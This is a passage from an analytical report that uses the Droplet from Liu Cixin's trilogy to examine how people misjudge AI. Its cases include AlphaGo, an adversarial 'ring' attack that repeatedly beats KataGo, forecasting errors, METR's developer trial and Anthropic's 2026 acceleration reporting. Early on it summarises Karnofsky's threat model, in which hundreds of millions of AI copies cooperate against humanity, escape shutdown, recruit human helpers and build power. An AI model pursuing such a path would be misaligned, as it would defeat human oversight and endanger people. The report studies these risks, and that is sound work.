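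10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁸.

That is nearly the population of the United States, all working at the level of a capable person. Karnofsky thinks that if the copies cooperated against humanity and found somewhere to run where nobody could switch them off, they could earn money, recruit human helpers and build up their strength as a hostile country might. But the copies might not cooperate, and as long as they run in their owner's data centre, someone can cut the power.

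AI in Karnofsky's scenario is more like the human fleet than the Droplet, because its strength lies in numbers and people can count data centres. His argument doesn't require that one small agent can beat a massed force, so it isn't refuted by the objection that the Droplet is far-fetched because no machine will ever be that far ahead.

In *Slopworld 2035*, a story with analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI that is dumber than people still ruins them, because hype, greed and overconfidence lead them to put it in charge of things it cannot do. The disaster is entirely a human blunder. The story is also fiction, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to it as much as to Liu's novel. But it is useful to read alongside the Droplet episode, because the same overconfidence causes the disaster in both, even though only Liu's humans face a superior enemy.

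### Catch up or hold back

People who accept the parable can still draw opposite policies from it, depending on why they think the fleet lost. Those who think it lost because it crowded round something it didn't understand can argue for slowing down and testing from a distance, while those who think it was behind technologically can argue for catching up.

A Chinese cybersecurity specialist drew the second kind of lesson in 2026, after reading Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. In a commentary, the specialist describes a generational gap between attack and defence, compares China's position to sharpening swords while the other side rolls out a Gatling gun, and calls for China to train its own security model that is at least as good. The specialist never mentions the Droplet, but does call the model a "dimensionality-reduction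 strike". This Chinese slang comes from a different weapon in the trilogy's *Death's End*, which an unknown civilization uses to destroy the Solar System by flattening it into two dimensions. Another important difference from the Droplet is that the specialist learned of the gap from a report the other side had published.

*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* also recommends developing AI faster, but as a precaution against alien AI. In *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, Chenchen Zhang describes a wider pattern of such reasoning in Chinese online debate, where people use the trilogy to argue that a permanent threat to survival justifies authoritarian rule and leaves no room for moral scruples.

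The novel offers little support for racing to build AI, because humanity arms itself twice and neither effort saves it. Real countries are in a better position, since no sophons are blocking their research and a country that is behind in AI can catch up. But their AI could turn on them, which the fleet's warships never did to their crews. Catching up reduces the danger from a rival with better AI, but a race leaves less time to prepare for an AI that its own makers cannot control. The comparison with the Droplet can't show which danger is greater, because the Droplet does exactly what the Trisolarans want.

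Some of the specialist's advice would suit either policy. The commentary recommends filling networks with decoys and watching for unusual behaviour, on the assumption that some intruders will get in regardless. A country could take these measures whether it was ahead or behind, and whether the intruder was a foreign government or an AI acting on its own.

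## Real cases in which people misjudged AI

This section uses cases in which people recorded a prediction and someone later recorded the result, because a novel can't show whether people tend to misjudge AI. None of the sources for these cases mentions the Droplet, so the comparisons with it are this report's own. The cases involve different kinds of mistakes. A forecaster can be wrong about how big the gap between two sides is, how fast it is changing, or what kind of advantage the other side has, and a test that catches one of these mistakes may miss another.

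### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players use stones to surround territory. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Fan said in an interview carried by Scientific American that he had expected to win. DeepMind published the games in January 2016 and arranged a match in Seoul that March against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade.

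Professionals studied AlphaGo's published games and, according to the University of Toronto, did not see it as an obvious winner against Lee. Lee himself thought AlphaGo had played slightly below his own level in October and had not had enough time to improve, though he added that in a year or two the result would be hard to guess. Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, had believed no program would beat a human for at least ten years. The Fan Hui games astonished him, but he still picked Lee. In *奇点降临* ("The singularity arrives", 2016), written just after the match, the computer scientist Gu Xianfeng recalls that both Ke and the veteran champion Nie Weiping had publicly expected an easy win for Lee. Lee had said he needed to win 5–0 because losing even one game would be a failure, but AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

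The professionals may well have read the games correctly, but the games were out of date. Lee had only ten early ones to analyse, according to the University of Alberta's *UAlberta-spawned AlphaGo program takes on world's top player*, and AlphaGo had spent the five months since then improving by playing against itself. DeepMind later published ratings of 3,144 for the version that beat Fan and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. On the usual rating formula, the newer version's expected score against the older one is

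1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−595/400)) ≈ 0.97.

Based on their ratings, the program Lee played would have won about 97 games in 100 against the version he had studied. Ratings that come partly from games between programs may exaggerate the difference a human would notice, but it was clearly large. Lee misjudged the size of the gap mainly because he didn't realize how fast it was changing. A few practice games against the March version would probably have corrected his estimate, but only DeepMind could have offered them.

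Ke Jie knew more about AlphaGo when he played it in May 2017 than Lee Sedol had in 2016, because he could study sixty fast games by a much stronger version than the one Lee faced. He still lost 3–0. Good information can correct a forecast without changing the result, and the same is true in the novel once the Droplet starts moving.

### A ring of stones

Lee did win the fourth game. AlphaGo had put the odds of his 78th move, a stone wedged into the centre of the board, at about one in ten thousand. The program replied with a mistake, but its estimate of its chances of winning stayed near 70% for several more moves and fell sharply only around move 87.

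In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues found a weakness that people could exploit repeatedly in KataGo, a free Go program that plays better than any human. They found it by training another program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it won the great majority of its games against KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned to use the same method without a computer's help during play.

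KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024 researchers tested that defence, a different type of neural network, and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Each defence helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

People overestimated how general KataGo's advantage was. It was far ahead of them at normal Go, so they naturally assumed it was ahead in every position. Ordinary testing did not correct the assumption, because strong players rarely produce such rings of stones. Finding the failure took someone who was looking for one and had unlimited attempts.

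The Droplet has no such weakness that the fleet could have used. The crew of *Blue Space* disabled a Droplet, but only by reaching inside it through a fourth dimension. Anyone who takes the Droplet as a model of superior AI will therefore expect such AI to have no weaknesses, and the Go programs are evidence against that. They don't show that every advanced system has a weakness people could find in time, because Wang's team could play KataGo as often as they liked and losing did them no harm.

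### A 2% chance of a gold medal

AlphaGo is a famous case because the experts were wrong, and a collection of famous mistakes will make people look like worse forecasters than they are. A forecasting tournament reduces this problem because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity between June and October 2022. Its follow-up report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people who had predicted unusually well on earlier questions, and the others were specialists in fields such as AI or nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

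Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Domain experts gave it an 8.6% chance. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold.

The Brier score, a standard way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25.

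| Group | Probability given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84 |

Both scores are very poor, but they come from only one question, and events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Stronger evidence of bias is that both groups also underestimated AI's scores on other benchmarks in the tournament. The experts did better on the Olympiad question, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so knowing the subject was not a general advantage.

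The forecasters knew what a gold medal was and roughly how far short AI fell in 2022, but they underestimated how fast it would improve. Testing the 2022 models more carefully would not have helped, and might have made the forecasts worse, since those models were poor at hard proofs. Testing later models did help. In July 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 points at that year's Olympiad, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on a problem. Anyone still forecasting 2% should have raised their estimate after seeing that result. Repeated measurement did not help the fleet in the novel, because people could not learn what the Droplet was made of from two centuries of updates on ship speeds.

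### Developers who felt faster

People can also expect too much of AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI tools on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

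Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Tasks with AI in fact took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 40% longer. When they had finished, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the three figures look like this:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| What developers expected | 76 |
| What they believed afterwards | 80 |
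| What it took | 119 |

The developers misjudged how much AI helped them, and even whether it helped at all. Each completed about fifteen tasks without noticing the mistake. Timing their own work would have only partly solved the problem, because people tend to use AI for the tasks that suit it, a bias that the random assignment removed. An earlier test could have corrected their forecast, but only if it was fairly careful.

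The sample was small, and these developers knew their projects so well that an AI assistant could add little. The result was also soon outdated. A later METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR thought this underestimated the speedup, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. People who kept citing the 2025 slowdown as a fact about AI in general were repeating Lee's mistake of judging a program by its old games.

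### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The most recent case concerns the speed of AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers of its own systems. It said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

METR had access to a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the details. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version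 was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. It was misleading because a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3, and because it left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the figure was above or below 2. Some well-informed outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration either.

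METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that judgment very uncertain.

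In informal polls, Anthropic staff gave a much larger estimate of their own speedup, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. The developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 ÷ 80). If the staff made the same error, they would still be about 8 times faster, but nobody knows whether their error was the same.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how such a large number could fit with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Computing power for training was not growing any faster, so the software side had to speed up by more than two, perhaps by two to three times. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to

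√(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The equal weighting is an assumption, and a different weighting would change the answer a good deal.

### What outsiders could see

Outsiders had some clues from Anthropic, which had disclosed that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from this that each researcher's output had more than doubled, though colleagues disagreed. Under Cotra's formula, doubling labour alone would make discovery only √2 (about 1.4) times as fast, so Kwa's lower limit did not contradict the August report.

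Published benchmark scores were ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, but traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's own index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, about five months ahead of schedule, but Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only one point above it. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at the released models could argue there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models made that hard to believe, but outsiders did not have them.

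They still lack much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also did not test the unreleased models itself. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from the companies.

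People misjudged speed here, and a test before the event could have revealed the mistake. Anthropic had already made the relevant measurements, but outsiders, much like Lee, had only old games to go on.

In May, an outside review of Anthropic's previous risk report by METR (2026) had already found a weakness in this reasoning. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

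On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed. Ten days later Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks have the same problem, because its models are close to the top score on more and more of them. When a model already gets nearly everything right, a better successor can score only slightly higher, so even Anthropic's own staff may find the next change of pace harder to see.
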